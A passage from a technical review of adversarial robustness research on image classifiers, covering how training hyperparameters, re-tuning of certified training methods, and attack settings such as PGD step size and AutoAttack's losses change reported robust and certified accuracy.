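Pang and colleagues changed several other settings one at a time. The next table lists the effects on WideResNet-34-10, relative to a baseline with 86.07% clean accuracy and 52.19% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Change from the baseline | Clean accuracy, points | AutoAttack, points |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 | −0.2 | −5.8 |
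| Adam instead of SGD with momentum | −5.1 | −5.7 |
| Training attack stops early | +2.2 to +2.7 | −2.0 to −2.8 |
| Batch normalisation in evaluation mode during the attack | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Gradual increase of the learning rate at the start | +0.3 to +0.6 | −0.1 to −0.4 |
| Gradual increase of the radius at the start | +0.4 to +0.7 | −0.1 to −0.5 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.1 to +0.1 | +0.5 to +0.8 |

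Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight separately. Its poor score may partly reflect a lack of tuning, since Pang and colleagues ran it with only one learning rate, 0.0001. A variant called AdamW scored even lower, at 45.8% under AutoAttack. In common implementations, AdamW shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction η·λ, the learning rate times the weight-decay coefficient. If λ stayed at the default of 0.0005, the shrinkage was about ten thousand times weaker than under SGD with momentum, and the network trained with practically no weight decay. The comparison of optimisers would then largely measure the effect of weight decay again.

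Batch size has a similar complication, because most of its apparent effect in experiments by Pang and colleagues came from an unsuitable learning rate. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, increasing the batch from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. A larger batch means fewer steps per epoch, so practitioners often raise the learning rate in proportion. When Pang and colleagues did so, accuracy under PGD with a batch of 512 reached 55.5%.

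Stopping the training attack early makes PGD take fewer steps once it has fooled the network, which produces milder training examples. This raised clean accuracy by over 2 points and lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by more. The apparent effect of a training setting can thus depend on the attack used in the final test.

Raising the learning rate or the radius gradually at the start of training, known as warm-up, hardly mattered. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label, gave a small gain. The batch normalisation mode mainly affected clean accuracy, so it can explain very little of the robustness gap between the TRADES code and that of Rice and colleagues.

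### Architecture

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared six architectures on CIFAR-10 in *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained each one twice, once normally to measure clean accuracy and once with PGD to measure robustness. WideResNet-28-10 had the highest clean accuracy, 96.5%, but came third in robust accuracy. AdaRKNet-62, designed to give stable outputs for perturbed inputs, had the highest robust accuracy but only the fifth-highest clean accuracy. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031 ranged from 47.3% to 50.2%.

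The six architectures differ by under 3 points, which is small next to the effect of the training settings. WideResNet-28-10 scored 48.7% in this comparison, whereas Rice and colleagues reported 57.7% for the same architecture with plain adversarial training, also under 20-step PGD and at nearly the same radius. This 9-point difference probably comes mostly from the training settings and the choice of checkpoint.

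Because of the ranking, Du and colleagues combined several designs instead of relying on one. Their network, DS-Net, runs four kinds of building block in parallel at each stage and learns during adversarial training how much weight to give each block's output. This avoids a separate architecture search, which would require many rounds of adversarial training.

### Attackers who cannot see the network

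The sweeps so far assume an attacker who knows the network's weights. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame studied two kinds of attacker without this knowledge. A transfer attacker trains substitute networks and tries perturbations computed on them against the target network. A query attacker sends images to the target and uses its outputs to search for a perturbation that works.

The target networks, mostly ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10, were trained normally, without adversarial examples. Each attack used 1,000 test images and a perturbation radius of 8/255. The transfer attack used ten substitute networks, and the query attack, SquareAttack, could send up to 500 queries. Zimmer and Karame tested single networks and ensembles, including an ensemble of three networks that were each trained on a separate third of the data. The table shows how the learning rate affected a single network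 and that ensemble.

| Learning rate | Single network: clean | Transfer attack | Query attack | Ensemble of three: clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | 75% | 62% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 2% | 44% |

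Zimmer and Karame summarise these results as gains of up to 64% from lower learning rates against transfer attacks and up to 28% from higher learning rates against query attacks. They do not state the baseline for these percentages. Both match differences in percentage points for the ensemble of three (66 − 2 and 48 − 20), so the baseline in each case is the worst learning rate in the sweep.

Compared with the default learning rate of 0.1, a rate of 0.001 raises the ensemble's accuracy under the transfer attack by 59 points but lowers its clean accuracy by 9 points. A rate of 0.4 brings no improvement against query attacks. The default was already about the best choice for those attacks, so the advice to raise the learning rate helps only someone who had set it too low.

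The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet. Lowering the value from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but reduced clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

Zimmer and Karame attribute both trends to the link between learning rate and smoothness. In a simple case, where the loss along some direction in weight space is a parabola with curvature h, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the steps grow without limit once h exceeds 2/η. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, or below 2,000 at 0.001. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Zimmer and Karame found that the loss also curved more sharply with respect to the pixels when the learning rate was lower.

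A query attacker then needs a smaller perturbation, according to the curvature bound. A transfer attacker instead needs the substitute's gradient to point in roughly the same direction as the target's. Zimmer and Karame measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The median was about 0.25 when the target was trained with a high learning rate and approached 0 as the rate fell. At low rates, a perturbation that steeply increases the substitute's loss is therefore close to a random direction for the target.

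They also offer a theorem, but it does not fully support their claim. It bounds the chance of a successful transfer by a sum of two terms, one for each network. The target's term is

ξ / ( m − ε·B·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σ·ε² )

Here ξ is the target's average loss on clean images, m the smallest loss it gives to any wrong label, B a limit on the size of its gradient, S the highest similarity between the two networks' gradients, and σ the target's curvature. A lower S makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller, which agrees with the argument. But a higher σ makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger, so with everything else equal, the bound is lower for smoother targets. Zimmer and Karame nevertheless conclude from the formula that less smooth targets resist transfer better. The measured fall in gradient similarity and the attack results support their conclusion better than the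 formula does.

All ten substitute networks used default training settings. An attacker who guessed that the target was trained with a low learning rate could train substitutes the same way, which might remove some of the protection.

The best weight decay depends on the attacker. In Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under PGD by about 7 percentage points. In Zimmer and Karame's ensemble of three models, the same change lowered accuracy under the transfer attack from 53% to 6% but raised it under the query attack from 41% to 46%. The two experiments also used different training methods, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

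Zimmer and Karame focus on learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size because they regard other choices as minor. They cite Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025), *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, which they summarise as finding that scheduler, optimiser and architecture have minimal effect on robustness. That may be true for transfer attacks, but it does not hold for adversarial training, where replacing SGD with Adam lowered the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' WideResNet under AutoAttack by almost 6 points.

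### Random seeds and combinations of settings

Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so two runs with identical settings give slightly different networks. Interpreting small differences in a sweep requires an estimate of this variation. Pang and colleagues trained their improved TRADES network with five random seeds and found a standard deviation under AutoAttack of 0.10 points at 8/255 and 0.24 points at 0.031. If other networks vary by similar amounts, the effect of weight decay is far larger than chance would produce, while the losses of 0.1 to 0.5 points from warm-up could easily be noise and the effect of label smoothing is borderline.

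The error margins that Rice and colleagues give describe variation over the last five epochs of training, so they do not show how much results vary between runs. Zimmer and Karame averaged three runs per setting, but their results suggest much larger variation. The single network with all settings at their defaults appears in four sweeps, and its accuracy under the query attack is 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%. With 1,000 test images, the choice of images alone would produce a standard error of only about 1.4 points. A difference of a few points between two settings in these sweeps therefore means little. The single network's drop from 26% to 13% at the lowest learning rate is more convincing, because accuracy declines fairly steadily across the range of learning rates.

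Most of these results also come from CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting is the best-supported exception, since Rice and colleagues observed it on four datasets. Pang and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and warn that their conclusions may not generalise to other datasets.

More fundamentally, changing one setting at a time cannot show how settings interact. Batch size and learning rate interact, as described above, and so do weight decay and activation function. Pang and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.0005, their best value for ReLU networks, made networks with several other activations perform much worse, so they used 0.00005 for those. Training length also interacts with the learning-rate schedule. Using one-step adversarial training and a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero, Rice and colleagues reached 46.8% robust accuracy in 50 epochs, slightly more than the best checkpoint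 from a 200-epoch run with sudden drops in learning rate. With too many epochs, the rise-and-fall schedule again led to robust overfitting.

Testing settings in combination takes many more training runs than changing one at a time. For four settings with four values each, changing one at a time takes 13 runs, while testing every combination takes 256. Using five seeds for each raises the totals to 65 and 1,280 runs of adversarial training.

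## Automated searches and re-tuned comparisons

Several groups have tested combinations of hyperparameter settings, either by training networks across a coarse grid or by letting a program choose each new combination based on the results so far. Some have also checked whether one defence still beats another after both have had the same amount of tuning.

### Several peaks with only two settings

Duesterwald and colleagues varied the training radius and the share of each batch that they replaced with adversarial examples. On each of two datasets, they trained a network ten times for each of 50 combinations (five radii and ten shares) and averaged the results. They used LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, for MNIST and a 32-layer residual network for SVHN. They tested the networks against PGD with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 (about 7.7 pixel levels) on SVHN. Without adversarial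 training, the networks scored 17.6% on MNIST and 0.4% on SVHN under this attack.

Clean accuracy tended to fall as either setting rose. Robust accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply, probably because the networks were too small to fit the strongest attacks. On SVHN, the plot of robust accuracy against the two settings also has several peaks. Someone who changes one setting at a time and keeps each improvement can end up on the nearest peak and miss a higher one. The plots may exaggerate the number of peaks, because they use cubic interpolation to fill in a grid of 900 points from 50 measured ones, and this can add false peaks.

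A separate grid search by Duesterwald and colleagues gives firmer evidence that SVHN has at least two good regions of hyperparameter settings. They ran the search twice, first for the highest robust accuracy alone and then with a limit on how much clean accuracy the network could lose.

| Dataset | Allowed loss of clean accuracy | Share of adversarial examples | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD |
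|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No limit | 0.86 | 0.49 | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| MNIST | 1.6 points | 0.49 | 0.22 | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| SVHN | No limit | 0.48 | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN | 14 points | 0.22 | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

On SVHN, giving up 1.7 points of robust accuracy brings 14.7 points of clean accuracy. Most users would prefer the network with higher clean accuracy, but it would rank lower on robust accuracy alone. The best training radius without a limit was also well above the test radius on both datasets, so training at the test radius would have missed these settings.

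Duesterwald and colleagues compared grid search, random search and a method that models earlier results to pick promising values. All three came close to their best result after about 50 trials, and the model-based method usually needed the fewest. The searches took little compute because they tuned only two hyperparameters.

### Separate settings for the two phases of training

Mendes and colleagues asked whether the learning rate, momentum and batch size should be the same in the ordinary and adversarial phases of training. They allowed two values for each of these three settings, two step sizes for the training attack, five ways of dividing the training time between the phases and four shares of adversarial examples. If both phases use the same three settings, there are 8 × 2 × 5 × 4 = 320 combinations. Letting those settings differ between the phases multiplies this by 8, to 2,560.

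Their experiments cover a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 on SVHN and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each network, they used two attack radii and varied the training length and number of PGD steps. They tested 19,208 configurations in about 50,000 GPU hours, or nearly six years on a single GPU.

The abstract reports that separate tuning reduces clean error by up to 80% and adversarial error by up to 43%. These are the largest relative reductions found across all possible settings for the ordinary phase, including bad ones. If the ordinary phase used a poor learning rate, reusing it in the adversarial phase does further damage, so choosing that phase's rate separately helps a great deal.

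Using separate settings helps less when the shared settings are already well tuned. Mendes and colleagues compared the best configuration of each kind and found that separate settings reduced error by at most about 30%. The geometric mean reductions were 9% for clean error and 5% for adversarial error. A 5% reduction would lower an adversarial error of 50% by 2.5 points, to 47.5%, which is still enough to reorder many published rankings.

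Even the averages may overstate the benefit. The larger search includes every configuration of the smaller one, so its best result can't be worse, and choosing the best of eight times as many runs makes a lucky result more likely. The networks in this comparison also trained for only 16 epochs, far fewer than in most published work. Some benefit is still plausible, because the largest gains came with lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase, when the network already classifies clean images well and needs only modest changes.

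### One-step training as a cheap test

To reduce the computation needed for such a search, Mendes and colleagues tested many settings with fewer PGD steps. Models trained with one step can suddenly lose their robustness, but the search only needs one-step training to rank settings in roughly the same order as 20-step training would. On ImageNet, one-step training cut the time per training run by a median of 54%.

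The search program, taKG, keeps a statistical model of how the error depends on the settings, the number of epochs and the number of PGD steps. Before choosing all three for each trial, it estimates how much information a trial would provide and how much computation it would take. Trials that take little computation rule out most poor settings, so the search needs fewer computationally intensive ones.

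On ImageNet, the errors after low-compute and high-compute training had correlations above 95%. For one-step training on SVHN, the correlation fell as low as 53% at the larger radius. Yet SVHN had the largest speed-up, with the search reaching a given quality 2.1 times as fast as the same program did when it could vary only the number of epochs. The speed-up on ImageNet was 1.28 times. On CIFAR-10 the search took 22 hours instead of 32, which is 31% less, though Mendes and colleagues describe the reduction as about 40%. A high correlation did not reliably indicate a large speed-up, at least in these three cases.

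Mendes and colleagues measured the speed-ups by replaying searches on results they had collected, and averaged the speed-ups over 20 random seeds. Because they published the dataset, other researchers can test search programs on it without training any networks. Collecting the dataset took far more computation than any of the searches replayed on it.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

Researchers have re-tuned published rankings most thoroughly in certified training. Most methods there rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), and a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how loose its bounds can be:

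h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1

The network classifies the input correctly when the margin m is positive. For the clean input x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, the neurons give h₁ = 0.7 and h₂ = 0.3, so m = 0.3 and the answer is correct. An attacker with a radius of 0.1 can choose any x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 and any x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3.

IBP carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both ranges are positive, so the neurons leave them unchanged. IBP's lower bound on the margin is then 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1, and its upper bound is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7. Because the lower bound is negative, IBP cannot certify this input.

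No attack succeeds. Both neurons stay active over the whole range, so x₁ cancels out and m = 2x₂ − 0.1, which is never below 0.1. The lower bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.6.

IBP training computes the loss at the pessimistic margin of −0.1 and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This can make the network more robust, but it can also just tighten the intervals. A neuron that is always off adds no uncertainty, and *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) cites earlier evidence that IBP training systematically switches neurons off. A network with fewer active neurons has less capacity to classify images, which is one reason IBP networks lose so much clean accuracy.

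CROWN-IBP, a refinement of IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers but expresses the output as a linear function of the inputs. In the example, x₁ would cancel, giving the exact minimum of 0.1. In larger networks, its bounds are tighter than IBP's but not exact.

### Mixing proof and attack

The newer methods SABR and MTL-IBP soften the pessimism of IBP by combining it with PGD. SABR places its smaller box, whose relative size is τ, near a bad point that PGD has found. In the example, the worst points have x₂ = 0.1. With τ = 0.5, a box that includes such a point has x₁ from 0.45 to 0.55 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.2, and the lower bound becomes 0.55 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0. For any τ, the bound is

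0.1 − 0.2τ

so it moves from the result of the attack at τ = 0 to the full IBP bound at τ = 1.

MTL-IBP instead averages the loss at the IBP bound and the loss under PGD, with weights α and 1 − α. If the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), a standard choice for two classes, it is 0.744 at the IBP bound of −0.1 and 0.644 at the PGD result of 0.1. With α = 0.5, the average is 0.694, almost the same as the 0.693 that SABR gives for τ = 0.5. The two methods are therefore closely related, and a large difference between their published scores is reason to suspect that one of them had better settings.

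With either mixture, a low training loss no longer proves robustness, because part of the loss comes from an attack. A separate program, the verifier, must therefore prove robustness for each test image after training. Exact verification is hard in the worst case, so researchers set a time limit per image and count any image that exceeds it as not certified.

### Six methods in one code base

Published scores for certified training were obtained with different training schedules, verifiers and time limits. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers also trained each network with three random seeds and reported only the best result. To compare methods fairly, they implemented six certified training methods in one library and used each to train CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with over 10 million parameters. They corrected batch normalisation in some earlier code and tuned each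 method's settings by grid search for the highest certified accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the certified accuracy of IBP and CROWN-IBP rose by 3.1 points each, while that of the four newer methods changed by between −0.3 and +1.2 points. The older methods had apparently received less tuning, which is to be expected when authors copy rival methods' scores from earlier papers. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points, so most of it did not come from unequal tuning.

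At larger radii, much less of the newer methods' lead remained. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's advantage over IBP fell from 0.47 to 0.13 points. Over three seeds, MTL-IBP averaged 35.2% and IBP 35.0%, with standard deviations of about 0.2 and 0.3 points, so the results are too close to tell which is better. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the best recent method's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 to 0.15 points, which is also close to the variation between seeds.

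The corrected code and the tuning both contributed to these gains, and Mao and colleagues argue that nobody can fully separate the two, because the corrected code makes new settings possible. In the one example they give, IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The published certified accuracy was 93.1%, the new code with the old settings reached 93.18%, and tuning raised this to 93.8%.

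The six methods also tend to fail on the same images. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, all six methods certify 4,311 and none certifies 2,350. If their failures were independent, these numbers would be about 507 and 35. The ranking therefore depends on the remaining third of the images.

### Comparing Pareto fronts

At 2/255, the grid search raised the certified accuracy of SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP but lowered their clean accuracy, by 3.9 points for CROWN-IBP. Some of the apparent improvement was only a different trade-off between the two, so Kaulen and colleagues compared whole Pareto fronts, the sets of configurations in which neither accuracy can improve without the other getting worse. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

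Each method had three searches of 100 trials on each benchmark. The first ten trials of each search used random settings. After that, a statistical model predicted both accuracies for untried settings, and the program chose the settings with the largest expected improvement to the front. The searches covered a dozen or more settings over wide ranges, including learning rate, training length at each stage, training radius and each method's own weights.

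Running a full verifier on every trial would have taken too much computation, so the search used quick bounds to estimate certified accuracy. The full verifier ran only on networks from the final front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last column shows one configuration from each front, chosen for high certified accuracy.

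| Method | Original paper: clean / certified | After grid search | After the 300-trial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |

CROWN-IBP gained the most from re-tuning. Its gap to MTL-IBP in certified accuracy fell from 9.3 points in the original papers to 3.6. Plain IBP did not catch up in the same way and still trails MTL-IBP by 8.6 points. The newer methods remain clearly ahead at this radius, but much of their original lead over CROWN-IBP came from its poor settings.

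Kaulen and colleagues describe the gain for CROWN-IBP as nearly 6% in clean accuracy. In the configuration they compare with the original result, clean accuracy rises by 5.3 points and certified accuracy by 5.9, so the figure fits the certified gain better. Besides being tuned differently, the original network had a different architecture and trained for longer, without some later improvements. However, when Kaulen and colleagues trained CROWN-IBP in their own code with settings from a later paper, clean accuracy was only 67.3%, which suggests that the settings explain most of the gain.

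At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP offer higher clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP offer higher certified accuracy, but the differences are modest. Both re-tuning studies therefore indicate little progress in certified training at this radius since IBP.

### The range of the search

The two studies' results differ most for SABR on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images, at a radius of 1/255. In the original papers, MTL-IBP led SABR by 8.7 points in clean accuracy and 5.6 points in certified accuracy. After a grid search by Mao and colleagues, it still led by 5.4 and 6.8 points, respectively. But in the search by Kaulen and colleagues, SABR reached 40.6% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy, better on both measures than the original MTL-IBP network. The tuned MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy led SABR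 by only 1.8 points on that measure and trailed it by 0.9 points in clean accuracy.

The difference probably comes from the range of τ searched. Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published values and tried only larger ones, and they used 0.4 on Tiny ImageNet. The best values in the later search were 0.001 and 0.002, at least 200 times smaller. With a box that small, SABR is almost the same as training against PGD. The earlier study tuned both methods, but its grid for SABR left out the values that work best.

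The grid for CROWN-IBP allowed the clean loss at most 30% of the weight, and the best setting found on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 gave the clean loss no weight. But the CROWN-IBP network with 60.9% certified accuracy ended training with more than 60% of the weight on the clean loss, which recent papers had dropped as unnecessary. Rice and colleagues' grid for weight decay also had a gap at small values.

In their wider search, Kaulen and colleagues allowed τ and α to range from 0.001 to 0.5. Several of the best values were at the ends of that range, so a still wider range might give better results. They also used batches of 512 images to make full use of their GPUs, although preliminary tests had shown that large batches lower accuracy.

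The quick bounds may also put the newer methods at a disadvantage. In tests by Mao and colleagues at 2/255, CROWN-IBP bounds certified 54.6% of images for an IBP network, and a full verifier certified 56.0%. For an MTL-IBP network, the figures were 23.3% and 64.4%. Kaulen and colleagues used somewhat tighter bounds, but the rank correlation between quick and full results on their MTL-IBP front was still only 0.33, based on ten networks. The search may therefore have discarded some of the best MTL-IBP settings. If so, MTL-IBP's lead over the older methods is larger than the re-tuned scores suggest.

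### Tuning on the test set

Most researchers working on certified training choose settings by their results on the test images and then report accuracy on the same images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main comparison to match earlier work, though they call the practice clearly problematic. When a search runs hundreds of trials, some configurations score well on the 10,000 test images partly by chance, and the search selects those configurations.

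To check the effect of tuning on test images, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10, using a held-out fifth of the training images to choose the settings and the test images to evaluate the chosen networks. The resulting fronts were worse than the test-tuned fronts for every method at 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255. The researchers conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

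The experiment probably gets the direction of the effect right but may overstate its size. Setting aside 10,000 images leaves fewer for training, which could itself lower accuracy unless the final networks trained on the full set. A shortage of training data seems to hurt robust training especially. A cleaner test would train on the same images in both cases and change only the images used to choose the settings. Rice and colleagues came closer to this by choosing a stopping epoch on held-out images, and they lost only 0.2 points, but they chose only that one setting.

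The results also depend on the random seed, and the search trained each configuration only once. When Kaulen and colleagues trained the chosen configurations with three seeds, some dominated others, so not all of them belonged on the front. The largest standard deviation was 0.5 points, and they treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant. By that standard, the gain for CROWN-IBP in the table above is significant, but the 0.1-point gap in certified accuracy between SABR and MTL-IBP is not.

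Better practice existed before these studies. Duesterwald and colleagues set aside 12,000 images for tuning in 2019 and reported accuracy on separate test images.

### The cost of equal tuning

A search of 300 trials takes a lot of computing time, even for a network as small as CNN7. Kaulen and colleagues ran each search and each verification on a single H100, a data-centre GPU. The table gives the hours for two of their three main benchmarks, rounded to the nearest ten.

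| Method | CIFAR-10 at 2/255: search | Verification | Tiny ImageNet at 1/255: search | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 100 | 230 | 760 | 410 |
| CROWN-IBP | 320 | 750 | 1,570 | 210 |
| SABR | 230 | 1,590 | 1,490 | 890 |
| MTL-IBP | 240 | 1,310 | 1,580 | 210 |

With CIFAR-10 at 8/255 included, the four methods took about 14,700 GPU-hours, or 20 months on one GPU. Verification took about half of this time. For SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took far longer than the hyperparameter search, because quick bounds fail on many images that a full verifier can certify.

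Much of the verification time goes to images that the verifier never resolves. Reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 left the fronts nearly unchanged. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than an order of magnitude, but in these examples the time fell by factors of 6.3 and 7.0. A limit ten times shorter can reduce the total by at most a factor of ten, and only if every image uses the full 1,000 seconds. On Tiny ImageNet, where the fronts needed a limit of 250 seconds, the time fell by about half.

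The search itself is harder to shorten, because although 50 trials per run usually approximated the front well, some important improvements appeared only after 75. Methods with a single weight between proof and attack can instead be tuned by varying that weight alone, which takes fewer runs. Kaulen and colleagues did this for MTL-IBP, training it with 20 values of the weight α and keeping all other settings as published. The full search was competitive with this sweep and in places better at 2/255, so 20 runs achieved much of what 300 did. However, the sweep needs good values for the other settings, which a new method does not yet have.

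Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that fair evaluation may limit the field to groups with large computing facilities, but judging by their figures, this depends on the benchmark. For a new method that needs about as much compute as MTL-IBP, a group with one H100 would need about 445 hours (just under three weeks) for a search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the shorter time limit. It could then compare its front with the published ones without tuning the older methods again. Tiny ImageNet would take about ten weeks. These figures cover one version of the method, and every substantial change during development would require another search.

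A small research group can also give every method the same, smaller number of trials and choose settings on held-out images. This gives each method equal tuning effort, but it favours methods that are easy to tune over those that are better once tuned. Kaulen and colleagues recommend developing networks that quick bounds can certify, which would save most of the verification time but would not shorten the hyperparameter search.

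## How the settings of the test attack change the result

The robust accuracy that an attack measures is only an upper bound on the true value, so a poorly tuned attack raises the measured score. The people who proposed the defence often choose the attack's settings.

If a network has a certified accuracy, its true robust accuracy lies between that figure and its accuracy under attack. One CROWN-IBP network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack overstates its robust accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Most networks on the leaderboard have no useful certificate, so only a stronger attack can show that their scores are too high.

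### Steps, step size, restarts and loss

*RoBIC* (2021), a proposal for a robustness benchmark, reports that the strength of an attack depends heavily on its parameters, which papers rarely state. For PGD, papers most readily state the number of steps, but extra steps strengthen the attack only if the step size is suitable.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 120, the radius is 8 levels, and the loss peaks at 121 when all other pixels stay fixed. From 118, a step of 6 levels moves the value to 124 and the next moves it back to 118, so it stays 3 levels from the peak however long the attack runs. With a step of 0.1 levels, twenty steps move the value by at most 2 levels, which is too little to explore the allowed range.

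Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, saw the same behaviour in real networks. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, from twice the radius down to a hundredth of it. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at very small step sizes, and those did not give better final results.

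Each restart runs the attack again from a new random point, and an image counts as robust only if every attempt fails. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts that ended at similar losses, so restarts probably add little for networks like theirs. Restarts mattered far more for k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then lowered it to 7.4% by running one of AutoAttack's components 30 times instead of once.

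The loss function can matter even more. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct label. Its gradient is

(p_y − 1)·∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i·∇ₓz_i

where the sum runs over the wrong labels and each z is a raw score (logit), from which the network computes the probabilities. If p_y rounds to exactly 1 and every other probability rounds to 0, the gradient is zero and PGD cannot move.

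A network with two classes might give an image scores of 200 and 0. The wrong label then has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0, so the gradient is also 0. Dividing both scores by 100 raises that probability to 12% and restores the gradient. The division does not change any image's label, so the two versions are equally robust, but PGD would fail on the first.

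Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 79.7% under an improved version of PGD with cross-entropy loss, but only 40.2% under AutoAttack. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that users have no settings to choose. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

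| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient of the ordinary loss | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | Pushes the image towards each of nine wrong labels in turn | 9 × 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that produces each of nine wrong labels | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and uses only the network's output scores | 5,000 queries |

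APGD (Auto-PGD) adjusts its own step size so that early steps explore widely and later ones refine the result. It starts with steps of twice the radius, large enough to cross the whole allowed range at once. It checks its progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 of the 100 steps, then at shorter intervals. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far.

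The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids the rounding problem. In its basic form it is

−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

With scores of 200 for the correct label and 190 and 100 for the next two, the loss is −10/100 = −0.1. Dividing all scores by 100 gives −0.1/1, which is the same value, so a defence cannot weaken this loss by inflating its scores.

Croce and Hein measured the effects of changing the loss and using adaptive steps on 43 defended networks. Of the fixed-step versions of PGD, the one that was most often strongest used momentum and a step size of a quarter of the radius. Average robust accuracy under this attack was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR, compared with 54.0% and 48.5% under APGD. Changing the loss lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while APGD's adaptive steps lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. For these networks,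 a report that gives the number of steps but not the loss omits the more important setting.

Combining different attacks lowers the score further, because they succeed on different images. For a network defended by bilateral adversarial training, the score is 31.2% under the strongest single attack and 29.4% under all four combined.

### Published scores under the fixed test

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, most of which had used PGD or a weaker attack. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for every network but one. For that network the two results differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The typical drop was about 4 points, but thirteen networks lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The table shows six CIFAR-10 networks, with TRADES tested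 at a radius of 0.031 and the others at 8/255.

| Defence | Original paper | APGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped adversarial training (Rice and colleagues) | 58% | 57.0% | 53.4% |
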